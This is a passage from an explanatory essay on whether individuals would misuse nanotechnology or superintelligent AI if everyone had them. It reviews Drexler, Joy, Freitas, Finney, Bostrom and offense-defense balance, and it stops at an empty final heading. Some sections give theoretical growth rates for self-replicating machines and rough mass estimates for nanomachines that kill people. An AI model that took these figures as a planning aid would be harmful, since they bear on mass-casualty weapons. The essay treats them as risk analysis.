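# Would individuals misuse destructive technologies such as nanotechnology if everyone had them after the Singularity?

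## The question and the terms it uses

Writers on advanced technology have asked for decades what would happen if every individual held the means of mass destruction. In the usual scenario, several billion people each have a machine or an AI system that can make or design almost anything on request, and no one checks the requests. Nearly everyone asks for ordinary things such as food, medicine or a better roof, but a few people might ask for a weapon. The question is whether anyone would do so, and whether anything would stop the result from killing a large part of humanity.

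In *The Return of the Krell Machine*, an essay named after an all-powerful device in the film *Forbidden Planet*, Harris (2001) described a manufacturing technology that could assemble, on command, any reasonably small and cool object that can exist on a planet's surface. The next problem would be who may give the commands, and Harris was not hopeful. He wrote that humanity had narrowly avoided a global nuclear exchange, and would not have come this far if all governments had owned nuclear weapons, "and still less if all people did."

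The AI version of the question is more recent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines everyone renting a "superintelligent genius in their pocket" (Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). Some people in the industry want roughly this. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote a 14-page letter in favor of personal superintelligence for everyone, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He argues that spreading the technology widely guards against concentrated power. This is a serious reason, and it counts against several remedies for individual misuse because they work by putting somebody in charge.

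### The Singularity, superintelligence and nanotechnology

The scenario is usually set "after the Singularity", a term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge used it for the point at which minds more capable than human ones begin to drive technological progress. These minds might be computers, networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. They would speed up progress, including the creation of still more capable minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

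Parts of the idea came before Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself, which would in turn design better ones. Vinge added the claim that human forecasts would stop working once there were minds much faster than ours. He reasoned that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran those experiments much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the animals.

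If nobody can predict anything past the Singularity, it is a little odd to ask whether people would misuse technology after it. Anyone asking must assume that people still exist, that they still have recognizably human motives, and that the machines still do what people tell them. Vinge doubted the last of these. He thought a machine of Good's kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Amodei makes the assumption openly, supposing first that AI systems do what humans want and then asking what humans will want. So the scenario describes a Singularity that has gone fairly well up to now. It may not even need a Singularity, since a cheap machine that made weapons on request would raise the same worry without any superhuman mind.

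"Superintelligence" is the more exact term for the minds in question. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses it to mean a system that can rapidly learn to far outperform an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, except those, like tic-tac-toe, where humans are already near the best possible performance.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed method of building objects atom by atom under computer control. Richard Feynman observed in 1959 that no known physical law seems to forbid it. K. Eric Drexler named the proposal and gave some design details in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The machines that most alarmed his readers were replicators, which make copies of themselves from the materials around them. Living cells are a partial precedent. Their ribosomes build whatever proteins strands of RNA specify, including the proteins for more ribosomes. Drexler's "assemblers" would follow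 a far wider range of instructions and build any chemically stable structure.

Even in theory, such machines have limits, which Harris acknowledged. Chemical bonds hold nanomachines together, so they cannot run very hot or move their parts arbitrarily fast. They need raw materials, and they can rearrange atoms but cannot turn one element into another, such as lead into gold. Even with these limits, Harris expected that self-copying machinery could fairly easily separate uranium isotopes, the hard step in making one kind of nuclear bomb, though the owner would still have to find the uranium.

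Harris also thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would arrive nearly together, whichever came first, because self-copying machines could build enormously complex computers, and a superintelligent computer would soon work out how to build self-copying machines. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) held that a mind able to solve the protein folding problem could reach nanotechnology about as fast as commercial laboratories could turn its orders for DNA into proteins. AI systems such as AlphaFold 2 now predict the structure of proteins well enough to help people design them, but no one has built an assembler. Yudkowsky's route therefore looks slower than it did in 2001, though this is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

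### Five conditions for a catastrophe

The scenario is also "unguided", meaning that no guardian system, enforced treaty or built-in restriction governs how the advanced technology is used. There is no benevolent superintelligence that blocks coercion everywhere, such as the "Sysop" Yudkowsky proposed. No inspectors have the power to shut down a workshop, and machines have no built-in block on making nerve gas. But murder is still a crime, the police still investigate, and people can still use their own machines to protect themselves.

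The closest concept in the academic literature is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses it in discussing the idea that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks the present world fits this description. Some safeguards do exist, however. Governments control the materials for nuclear weapons fairly well, and some AI companies block requests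 for help with biological weapons.

For individual misuse to end in catastrophe in an unguided world, five things must all be true:

1. The destructive technology is possible.
2. It is widely available.
3. Someone is willing to use it.
4. Nobody stops that person beforehand.
5. Defenses fail afterward.

The catastrophe requires all of these conditions, and every proposal in the later sections tries to prevent at least one. People who want to give up a technology hope that nobody ever works out how to build it. Restricted machines and AI models would keep dangerous uses out of most people's reach. Surveillance and a guardian AI would catch the attacker in time. Vaccines, shelters and automated defenses would limit the damage of an attack. Hardly anyone proposes making everyone unwilling to attack, though people do argue about how rare willing attackers are.

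Multiplying a separate probability for each line would be misleading because the lines affect one another. Wide availability puts the weapon within reach of more people who might be willing to use it, but it also gives the same tools to everyone who would like to stop them. Whether the weapon is possible and whether people can get it are facts about the world at a given time. Willingness, prevention and defense are questions that recur with each new person and attempt, so a safeguard that works almost every time may still fail once among billions of people.

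The list covers deliberate acts by individuals and small groups. Other routes to disaster need other remedies, and it helps to keep them apart.

People can cause harm by accident, without any bad motive. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands.

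War between states usually needs no unusual motive either. Bostrom distinguishes it from individual misuse by asking whether normal incentives would lead a normal actor to do the damage. If a handful of governments could launch a nuclear first strike and only one actor in a million would choose to, there would be little to fear. The danger comes from incentives, such as the fear of being struck first, that would lead almost any government in that position to strike. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, so individual misuse becomes a danger when so many people are able to do it that they include the few who want to.

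The remaining case is an AI system that does harm on its own initiative. Amodei treats this as a separate problem from misuse. Nielsen regards it as one special case of a broader danger, the discovery of destructive technologies that are hard to defend against. Both views are reasonable, but the separation matters for a question about people because an AI that obeys its user perfectly would not rebel, but the user could still ask it to help create a plague.

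### The offense-defense balance

How well defenses hold depends a good deal on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. For example, anyone can start a fire with a match, but protecting a country against fire takes special building materials, a fire code, alarms, inspectors and fire brigades. Nielsen puts the US cost at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. That money goes toward protecting whatever a match might ignite rather than making matches safe.

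Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turn the idea into a ratio. Let *D* be what the defender spends and *A* what the attacker spends, and fix some level of success that the attacker is aiming for. The balance is then

*R* = *D* ÷ (the smallest *A* that gives the attacker that level of success)

and a larger *R* means an easier attack. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, *R* is one third. If a one-dollar box of matches can defeat $100,000 worth of fire protection (these figures are invented), *R* is 100,000.

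The ratio depends on the goal, the form of attack and the opponents, so neither nanotechnology nor AI has a single balance between attack and defense. It also changes with the amount spent. A wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it, so finishing the wall makes it much more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both models, when the two sides raised their spending together, the attacker gained at first and the defender gained later, once few gaps in the defense remained.

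The balance between offense and defense is hard to predict for the technologies in the scenario because nobody has built them yet. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists AI uses that help defenders, such as better threat detection, and uses that help attackers, such as automated cyberattacks. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology and expects defensive measures to provide only limited help there. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that no existing shield survives a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but when he considered whether offense still wins at the limit of achievable technology, he wrote, "It could go either way."

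A society can survive even when attack is cheaper than defense. Arson is cheap and fire protection is expensive, yet cities are still standing, because a whole society can spend many times more than an arsonist and because one fire does not burn everything. The second reason may not apply to nanotechnology, since the damage from a single attack might not stay contained.

### One ruinous act, or many survivable ones

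A technology can threaten civilization by making one hugely destructive act fairly easy, or by making less destructive acts so easy that they happen constantly. Bostrom uses two cases to separate these threats. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That would be frightening, but most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same five people could spend the year producing a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years. The two cases require the same effort, and presumably the same number of people would be willing to make it.

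The other extreme is a hydrogen bomb that an average person could easily build. No single bomber could ruin civilization with it, since carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. But Bostrom thinks there would be hundreds of separate bombers. He counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or if something equally bad happens, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent of about eight billion people is 1.2 billion, the entire population of 120 cities of ten million each.

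The distinction matters because people learn from disasters they survive. The first commercial jet, the De Havilland Comet, suffered three fatal mid-air break-ups in its first year of service, according to Nielsen, and the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the past half century. A society that lost a town to a homemade weapon would presumably start inspecting the machines that made it, so the unguided world would not stay unguided for long. But learning from disasters doesn't help if the first successful attack kills most of the people who might have learned from it. Two people can therefore agree on how many would-be mass murderers there are and still disagree about the outcome, because only one of them expects society to survive the first attack and learn from it.

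Learning also takes time. Nielsen notes that defenses requiring a whole society to cooperate develop only as fast as its institutions act, and new weapons might arrive faster. Would-be attackers learn too, and Bostrom observes that after the first homemade nuclear attack, everyone would know such attacks were possible. A series of attacks that a society could survive over fifty years might destroy it if they all came in the same month.

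## 1986 to 1999: self-replicating machines and the first plans to contain them

The idea of a dangerous self-copying machine is older than nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that could grow into a complete industrial complex, able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson said that unwise use of the machine would offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster." He assumed that humans would always control the programs but didn't specify which humans. In 1986 Drexler described a self-copying machine in enough detail to calculate how fast it would multiply, and he spent much of two chapters on how to keep it from people who would misuse it.

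### How an assembler would copy itself

The assembler in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The whole machine contains about a million atoms. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape that controls where the arm moves and which chemical tool it carries at its tip. Conveyors bring in fuel and small groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished object, and a chemical reaction bonds it in place.

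Drexler thought one assembler arm could place about a million atoms a second. Fast enzymes already process almost that many molecules in a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often.

An assembler could not reproduce alone. A full replicator would also need the tape, the reader, extra arms to hold the work, machinery to process raw chemicals, and probably a simple mechanical computer of about 100 million atoms. Drexler estimated that the parts would total less than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. Assembling a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take under good conditions.

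The same machine could build something else of its own size just as quickly. Drexler described a vat in which reprogrammed replicators grow a rocket engine in less than a day. He wrote that a well-designed assembler system would differ from a replicator only in its programming. That helps manufacturers, but it makes misuse hard to prevent, because anyone who could change the tape in a rocket-engine factory could have it make weapons or endless copies of itself.

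### The doubling arithmetic

A single replicator making copies one at a time would produce 36 in ten hours. If every copy also made copies at that rate, the population would double 36 times in the same ten hours, to more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they did not run out of chemicals long before.

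Suppose a replicator weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a bacterium, and can turn living matter into copies of itself. The dry mass of everything alive on Earth is roughly 10¹⁵ kg. Then

growth needed = 10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ = 10³⁰

doublings needed = log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100

time = 100 × 1,000 seconds = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

The starting mass hardly matters, because releasing a thousand replicators instead of one would save an attacker only ten doublings, or less than three hours. Halfway through, after 14 hours, the replicators together weigh about a kilogram. Nearly all the destruction comes in the last two hours, before which they have consumed less than 1 percent of the living world. A defender who needed a full day to notice and respond would face about 100 million tons of replicators.

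The 28-hour figure is a minimum because it assumes that every copy always has food and energy within reach. In a real outbreak, replicators in the middle of a growing mass would be surrounded only by other replicators. Robert Freitas later worked out other physical limits, such as waste heat, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). If each doubling took a hundred times as long, the same growth would take about 116 days. Whether a defense could work therefore depends heavily on how much real conditions would slow the replicators.

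Drexler wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People interested in nanotechnology were already calling this the "gray goo problem", though he pointed out that the replicators would not have to be gray or gooey.

### Whom Drexler feared

Drexler gave more space to governments than to gray goo, which became the best-known part of the book. He expected states to take the leading role in developing assemblers. The first state to develop them could build a huge arsenal within days, make programmable "germs" for war, and fill its territory with tiny surveillance devices. A state that also had advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers, and he thought a totalitarian one might kill them.

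Drexler took accidents seriously but considered them manageable. Engineers could give replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. Redundant copies of the instructions would keep errors from building up. He called theft and abuse "a different and greater problem" because the designers would face intelligent opponents. Such an opponent could design a replicator without a counter.

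Drexler mentioned individuals mostly in passing and hardly discussed terrorists. He wrote that a "hacker in a basement" might be close to a breakthrough without anyone knowing, and he listed hobbyists among the problems that a balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union would not solve.

By 1991 deliberate abuse had become the central concern. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, argued that runaway replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident. Someone would first have to build a tough machine that could eat almost anything, and then rely on a few safeguards. The chapter compared this to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch. An industrial replicator would need special chemicals, and could no more escape into the wild than a car could start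 refueling itself from tree sap.

They were much less reassuring about abuse. They wrote that if anyone were free to build anything, someone would eventually combine the designs that became available into a dangerous replicator and release it, perhaps "out of sheer spite." This is about as direct an answer as the early literature gives to whether someone would misuse the technology.

They did not expect terrorism with nanotechnology soon, though. They observed that nerve gas is not very hard to make and that no terrorist had yet destroyed a city with it, so they thought nanotechnology terrorism was not an immediate concern as long as nanotechnology was harder to make than nerve gas. They also expected warnings, because causes attract protesters before stone-throwers and produce letter bombs before car bombs.

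The record on nerve gas is evidence that most people who could get a terrible weapon don't use it. But a nerve gas attack takes far more commitment than releasing a replicator would, because the poisoner must make and spread every liter, while a replicator would copy itself. The argument about warnings applies better to political movements than to loners, since a man with a private grudge may never go through a protest phase.

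### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

Drexler's first remedy was to give people machines that could make nearly anything except weapons and dangerous replicators. These "limited assemblers" would make houses, cars, computers and toothbrushes, and would either not copy themselves or stop after a fixed number of copies. They would have no program for making a bomb, and reprogramming them would take special tools that only another assembler could build. Drexler also hoped that cheap goods would leave most people with no reason to steal an unrestricted assembler or develop their own.

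The weak point is that somebody must keep unrestricted assemblers, if only to build the limited ones. A thief who took one could use it to make the tools that unlock the rest. Regulators would also have to judge what a buyer could do by combining several approved products, which is much harder than checking each product.

Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely. Drexler proposed giving them the sealed assembler laboratory, a computer accessory about the size of a thumb. The workspace at its center is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. The device surrounds this workspace with layers of sensors, a small demolition charge of metal and oxidizer, heat insulation and a thick shell of stressed diamond composite. Any attempt to open the device sets off the charge, which burns in a fraction of a second and destroys everything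 inside, while the shell contains the blast.

Users would watch a screen and move a simulated arm with a joystick, and a real arm inside the laboratory would make the same movements. Only information could leave the device. Hobbyists could safely build even voracious replicators in it, and any useful design would go through public review before limited assemblers made it for general sale. The small scale makes this containment more plausible, because a wall one centimeter thick around a machine one micron across is, in proportion, like a wall kilometers thick around a person.

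But a weapon design is also information. An attacker could use a sealed laboratory to develop and test a replicator until it worked, then keep the plans. Building it outside would still require an unrestricted assembler, so the scheme would depend on keeping those machines scarce. In the 1991 version, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit suggested that a developer in Texas might run experiments in a remote laboratory in Maine with "the security and secrecy of a Swiss bank." That secrecy would make the problem worse, because operators who kept their customers' work confidential would have trouble noticing that a customer was developing a weapon.

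### Keeping the lead, and active shields

Neither restriction would help if the first people to build an assembler sold it to everyone. Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to build assemblers first and stay ahead. He thought a ban would fail, since biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, profitable steps with no obvious place to stop, and inspectors could not find microscopic machines. Only detailed policing of the whole world could stop independent development indefinitely, and he thought that if anything like a modern government did the policing, it would be about as dangerous as the threat itself.

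The leaders could prolong their lead by destroying the records of how they built the first assemblers. Those early machines would use specially designed proteins, which would soon be obsolete. Without the designs, an amateur would have to repeat the whole development process. Drexler called this and the other restrictions "delaying tactics". He acknowledged that they would concentrate power more than ever before in history, and hoped that checks and balances, a free press and public scrutiny would restrain the people who held it.

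Engineers and hobbyists would use the time gained to develop active shields, automated defenses that would work somewhat like white blood cells, spreading through the environment to detect and destroy dangerous replicators. They would hold contests inside sealed laboratories, with some players designing threats and others defenses, and would later test the best defenses in Earthlike environments in space. If an individual got hold of an unrestricted assembler and used it to attack, the shields would stop the attack from spreading.

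Drexler accepted that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems to stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so attacks would become possible before defenses did. He thought defenders would win after that, for three reasons. They would be fighting on their own territory, with stockpiles and allies. An attacker inside that territory could use only what he had gathered in secret. And if automated engineering were a million times faster than human work, a one-year lead would give the defenders the equivalent of a million years of human development.

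The third reason is the strongest, but it depends on the defenders keeping that engineering power largely to themselves. If everyone had it, attackers could use it too. The comparison with immune systems is also weaker support than Drexler needed. Immune systems fail often, as he acknowledged, and species survive partly because an infection that kills one animal usually leaves others alive. The biosphere might not recover from even one failure of a shield meant to protect all of it.

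Yudkowsky (1999) called active shields "a pipe dream" in *Re: Major Technologies*, a mailing-list message sent that January. He allowed that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but expected "military red goo", meaning replicators built as weapons, to beat them every time. He also predicted that researchers would naively publish how to build nanotechnology and that someone would then reduce the Earth to gray goo. He gave little argument for either prediction in the message, and by 2001 he was less sure that attackers would win.

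Meanwhile the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organization associated with Drexler, turned some of his ideas into professional rules, the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology* of 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, report that they forbade replicators able to copy themselves in a natural environment. They also called for encrypted instructions, records of every replication and, where possible, sharing the manufacturing technology only with responsible people who had agreed to the rules. Dyson thought the rules were "a bit too cautious." Because they were voluntary, they could guide careful builders and make theft harder, but they could not stop anyone who wanted to do harm and already had the means.

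### Gubrud on war between states

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, thought the greatest danger came from rival states, which he argued could not keep a stable peace once they had assemblers (*Nanotechnology and International Security*, 1997). If factories can double themselves every 15 minutes, a country that starts its military buildup one hour late falls behind by a factor of 16. Each side therefore has a strong reason to start first. Once their forces mingle at sea and in orbit, each also has a reason to shoot first, because a surprise attack everywhere at once could destroy much of the other side's force before it responds.

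Because ordinary fear between governments would drive such a war, Gubrud proposed a political remedy, arms control with intrusive inspection, that would eventually lead to a single international security system.

He was skeptical of the exotic weapons that dominate stories about individual misuse. He wrote that a self-copying germ that kills people with certain DNA patterns was possible, but that it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against and would not defeat an army of machines. He also doubted that a small team could build assemblers in the near term, and expected a serious program to cost billions of dollars.

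The cost is a good reason to expect states to have assemblers before individuals do, but it is little evidence about who could use them once copying had made them cheap. Gubrud's case against the germ applies only in part to individuals. Someone who hopes to win a war would care that a weapon endangers its maker and is useless against an army, but someone who only wants people to die may not. Only his claim that defense would be easy applies to both, and he did not argue for it in detail.

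### Nanarchy and blue goo

An active shield with wider powers becomes a police force. "Blue goo" was slang for nanomachines that would do this work, protecting people from gray goo and other harmful nanomachines and perhaps enforcing laws. Miller (2001) defined the broader political idea, "nanarchy", as automatic government and law enforcement by nanomachines or robots "without any human control". The machines would enforce certain policies and block any attempt to overthrow them or to reprogram them outside permitted channels. The definition comes from a glossary of transhumanist terms that the researcher Anders Sandberg compiled.

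The word "nanarchy" is associated with the circle around *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine that Max More founded and edited, but it is uncertain where the word first appeared in print. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, lists 17 issues of the magazine between 1988 and 1996. In 1993 the magazine published an interview with Mark Miller, the computer scientist who defined the term.

Drexler had already made the case for a similar defense without day-to-day human control. In 1986 he described an automated system in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general could command it, and nobody could use it to attack because it couldn't be aimed. Nanarchy would apply the same reasoning to crime. Nanomachines throughout the environment could stop a person from building a dangerous replicator, and no corrupt official could order them to allow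 this or use them against a political opponent.

Whoever wrote the original rules would still have ruled over everyone, and a mistake in them could be very hard to correct. If the permitted ways of changing the program were broad, an attacker might use them to switch off the protection, but if they were narrow, people might have to live indefinitely under a law that no longer suited them. A missile shield can work with one simple rule, but machines that police individuals would have to distinguish a weapon from a medicine or an unfamiliar experiment, which is hard to do with fixed rules.

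## 2000: the call to give up dangerous technologies and the replies to it

Until 2000, few people outside nanotechnology circles worried about what one person might do with a replicator. Bill Joy brought the worry to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired* (Joy, 2000). Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so critics could hardly dismiss him as someone who disliked machines. He argued for what he called relinquishment, giving up some lines of research because they would put mass destruction within the reach of individuals.

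### Joy's argument

Joy treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because he thought they shared two dangerous features. They would require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, and their products could copy themselves.

Joy contrasted the new technologies with nuclear weapons. A bomb maker needs information that governments protect, as well as enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to get. Even if the information leaks, the material can still be guarded. Joy thought the new technologies would lack this second barrier, since anyone can copy an idea once it is out. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A similar passage in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *May / June 2000 Bulletin* (2000) adds that the new technologies would probably be small and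 portable, making them even harder to control.

Secrecy was unlikely too, because companies were developing these technologies for profit. Nuclear research had separated fairly well into civilian and military work, and instruments could detect weapons tests by their radioactivity. Joy saw no such division in genetics or nanotechnology, where the same work might lead to a medicine or a weapon.

Self-replication multiplies the harm. A bomb explodes once, but a self-copying machine or germ can become many, so an attacker only has to make the first one. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying was a nuisance that might take down a service, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

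Joy's argument also depends on someone being willing to attack. His main example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. One of his bombs badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. He also recalled *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a biologist releases a new disease to avenge his murdered family. Joy thought an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because a nanotechnological weapon could spare a chosen region or genetic group. He did not estimate how many people would be willing to attack.

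Joy considered and rejected two ways to avoid the danger. He argued that moving into space would abandon most people on Earth, and that the settlers might take the danger with them. He thought Drexler's active shields would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge and the making of certain products.

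Joy modeled his proposal on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and above all on the earlier US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the United States had realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would eventually arm its enemies. That reasoning applies well to replicators. The treaties are a weaker precedent because they ban weapons but leave biologists free to study germs. The biological treaty also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it.

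Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as buildings, on a scale nobody had tried, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. Companies would want new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

### Freitas on how fast gray goo could spread

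Joy repeated Drexler's warning that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The same month, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, checked whether physics would allow it. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and a "biovorous" replicator feeds on living things.

Freitas's most important limit is heat. A replicator breaks and remakes chemical bonds, and some of the energy escapes as heat. He used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules (MJ) for every kilogram of finished product, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. He put the mass of the living world at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, which includes water, unlike the dry mass used in the earlier doubling calculation.

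The Earth can only get rid of heat so fast. In Freitas's simplified model it absorbs about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. If the surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more. Replicators could therefore release heat at that rate without warming the planet any further. For the last doubling, in which they finish off the biosphere, his figures give

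heat released = 100 MJ/kg × 5 × 10¹⁵ kg = 5 × 10²³ joules

time = 5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 19 months

Freitas rounded this to 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought it was close to what climate monitoring would notice immediately.

If the replicators spread faster, they release the same heat in less time, so the planet gets hotter and they become easier to detect. If their last doubling took only 12 days, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water. At still higher temperatures, the replicators' food would burn.

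The 20-month figure could be too low or too high. It seems to cover only the last doubling, and the earlier doublings together would take about as long under the same heat limit. But Freitas also applied Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ per kilogram of product to every kilogram of living matter, though at most 23 percent of that matter, the carbon, could end up in the new machines. The heat might therefore be several times lower and the spread several times faster.

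Freitas also considered a hotter case in which the replicators can double every 100 seconds and the average surface temperature rises to 27°C. They would reach the heat limit at about 50 million tons, or 0.001 percent of the biosphere's mass. With food always within reach, that would take less than three hours. After that they could add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Heat would therefore barely slow an outbreak in its first few hours, but it would make the outbreak conspicuous while nearly all of the biosphere was still intact.

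Other limits matter less. Replicators carried by the wind from a single site would take about 30 days to reach the whole planet, but only six hours if someone released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. The known designs used far more sulfur than living things contain, so a shortage of sulfur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

Replicators could spread slowly enough that their heat would not be detected, but Freitas estimated that they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere each year to outpace plant regrowth. Such an attack would take many years, during which people could find the machines by sampling soil and water.

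One of Freitas's scenarios leaves much less time to respond. "Gray dust" would float in the air, build itself from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. It could blot out the sun two days after the release of a single replicator, if the wind spread it fast enough. Instruments of the time would detect the dimming only when the dust blocked about 1 percent of the light, about three and a half hours before it blocked all of it. Freitas proposed clearing the air with fine nets carried by robots, launched in 88-kilogram loads from sites in a million towns. One sweep would take about a day if the robots were already built and in place.

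Because of this need for preparation, he recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological replicators that forage for themselves, though computer simulations of them could continue. He also wanted satellites to watch the whole Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research program to develop countermeasures and, eventually, monitoring on land, at sea and in the air. The moratorium is a form of relinquishment, though much narrower than Joy's.

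### Finney's criticisms

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, replied in May in a mailing list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusion Freitas drew from them was far too comforting.

Finney called the 20-month case absurd because it supposes that replicators could eat the whole biosphere while trying to stay unnoticed. People would notice the loss of New York before they noticed a change in temperature. This is a fair objection to the scenario, but it barely weakens the conclusion, because an attacker who doesn't try to hide loses surprise.

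His objection about efficiency is more serious. The times depend directly on the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, which Drexler had meant for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try hard to save it. Plants already need only about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. At 10 MJ, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. At 0.1 MJ, which Drexler thought possible in theory, Finney expected the process to finish within minutes. That is too pessimistic for the case in Freitas's table where the last doubling takes nearly three hours at 27°C. Still, a few hours would hardly help a defender who had not prepared.

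Finney also pointed out that detecting an outbreak does not stop it. Freitas had described defensive robots that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. About 10²¹ robots would be needed, with a total volume of 1,000 cubic meters, and they would draw about 10 gigawatts. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. Freitas had, in effect, compared very advanced defenders with attackers less efficient than grass. Crude replicators might come decades before such a shield, and people would then be unable to act on the warning that the heat limit gave them.

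### An attacker who targets people

Gray goo is an inefficient way to kill people, because humans make up a tiny part of the living world and an attacker would not need to consume the forests too. The heat limit applies to converting about 10¹⁵ kg of matter into machines, and is almost irrelevant to a small number of machines built to kill.

Freitas partly recognized this. He described a two-phase attack in which replicators first multiply quietly near their target, then stop copying themselves and start destroying it. In the first phase, defenders have three advantages. They can prepare in advance, they can concentrate on fighting while the attacking machines must also copy themselves, and wrecking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction begins, only preparation remains a full advantage.

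He then calculated what mass of machines could kill a person by drilling through tissue. About 40 grams could do it in a second, while a milligram would need about 60 years. By the same formula, roughly 0.15 grams would kill within a day, so killing eight billion people in that time would take about 1,200 tons. At 100 MJ per kilogram, building that many machines would release less heat than the Earth receives from the Sun in a thousandth of a second.

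An infrared satellite watching for a global spread would not detect that, so the limits on gray goo barely constrain someone who wants to kill people. The attacker would still have to get the machines into everyone's body, a hard problem that the formula doesn't include. But diseases already spread from person to person without heating the planet.

Freitas proposes defending against this attack with about 100 billion monitoring robots in each person's bloodstream and tissues, which together would take up only a tenth of a cubic centimeter. They would check every cell once a day and find a milligram of intruders almost at once. This would be a good defense if it worked, but everyone would have to carry the robots, and whoever wrote their software would have machines inside every living person.

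### Whether a ban would disarm the defenders

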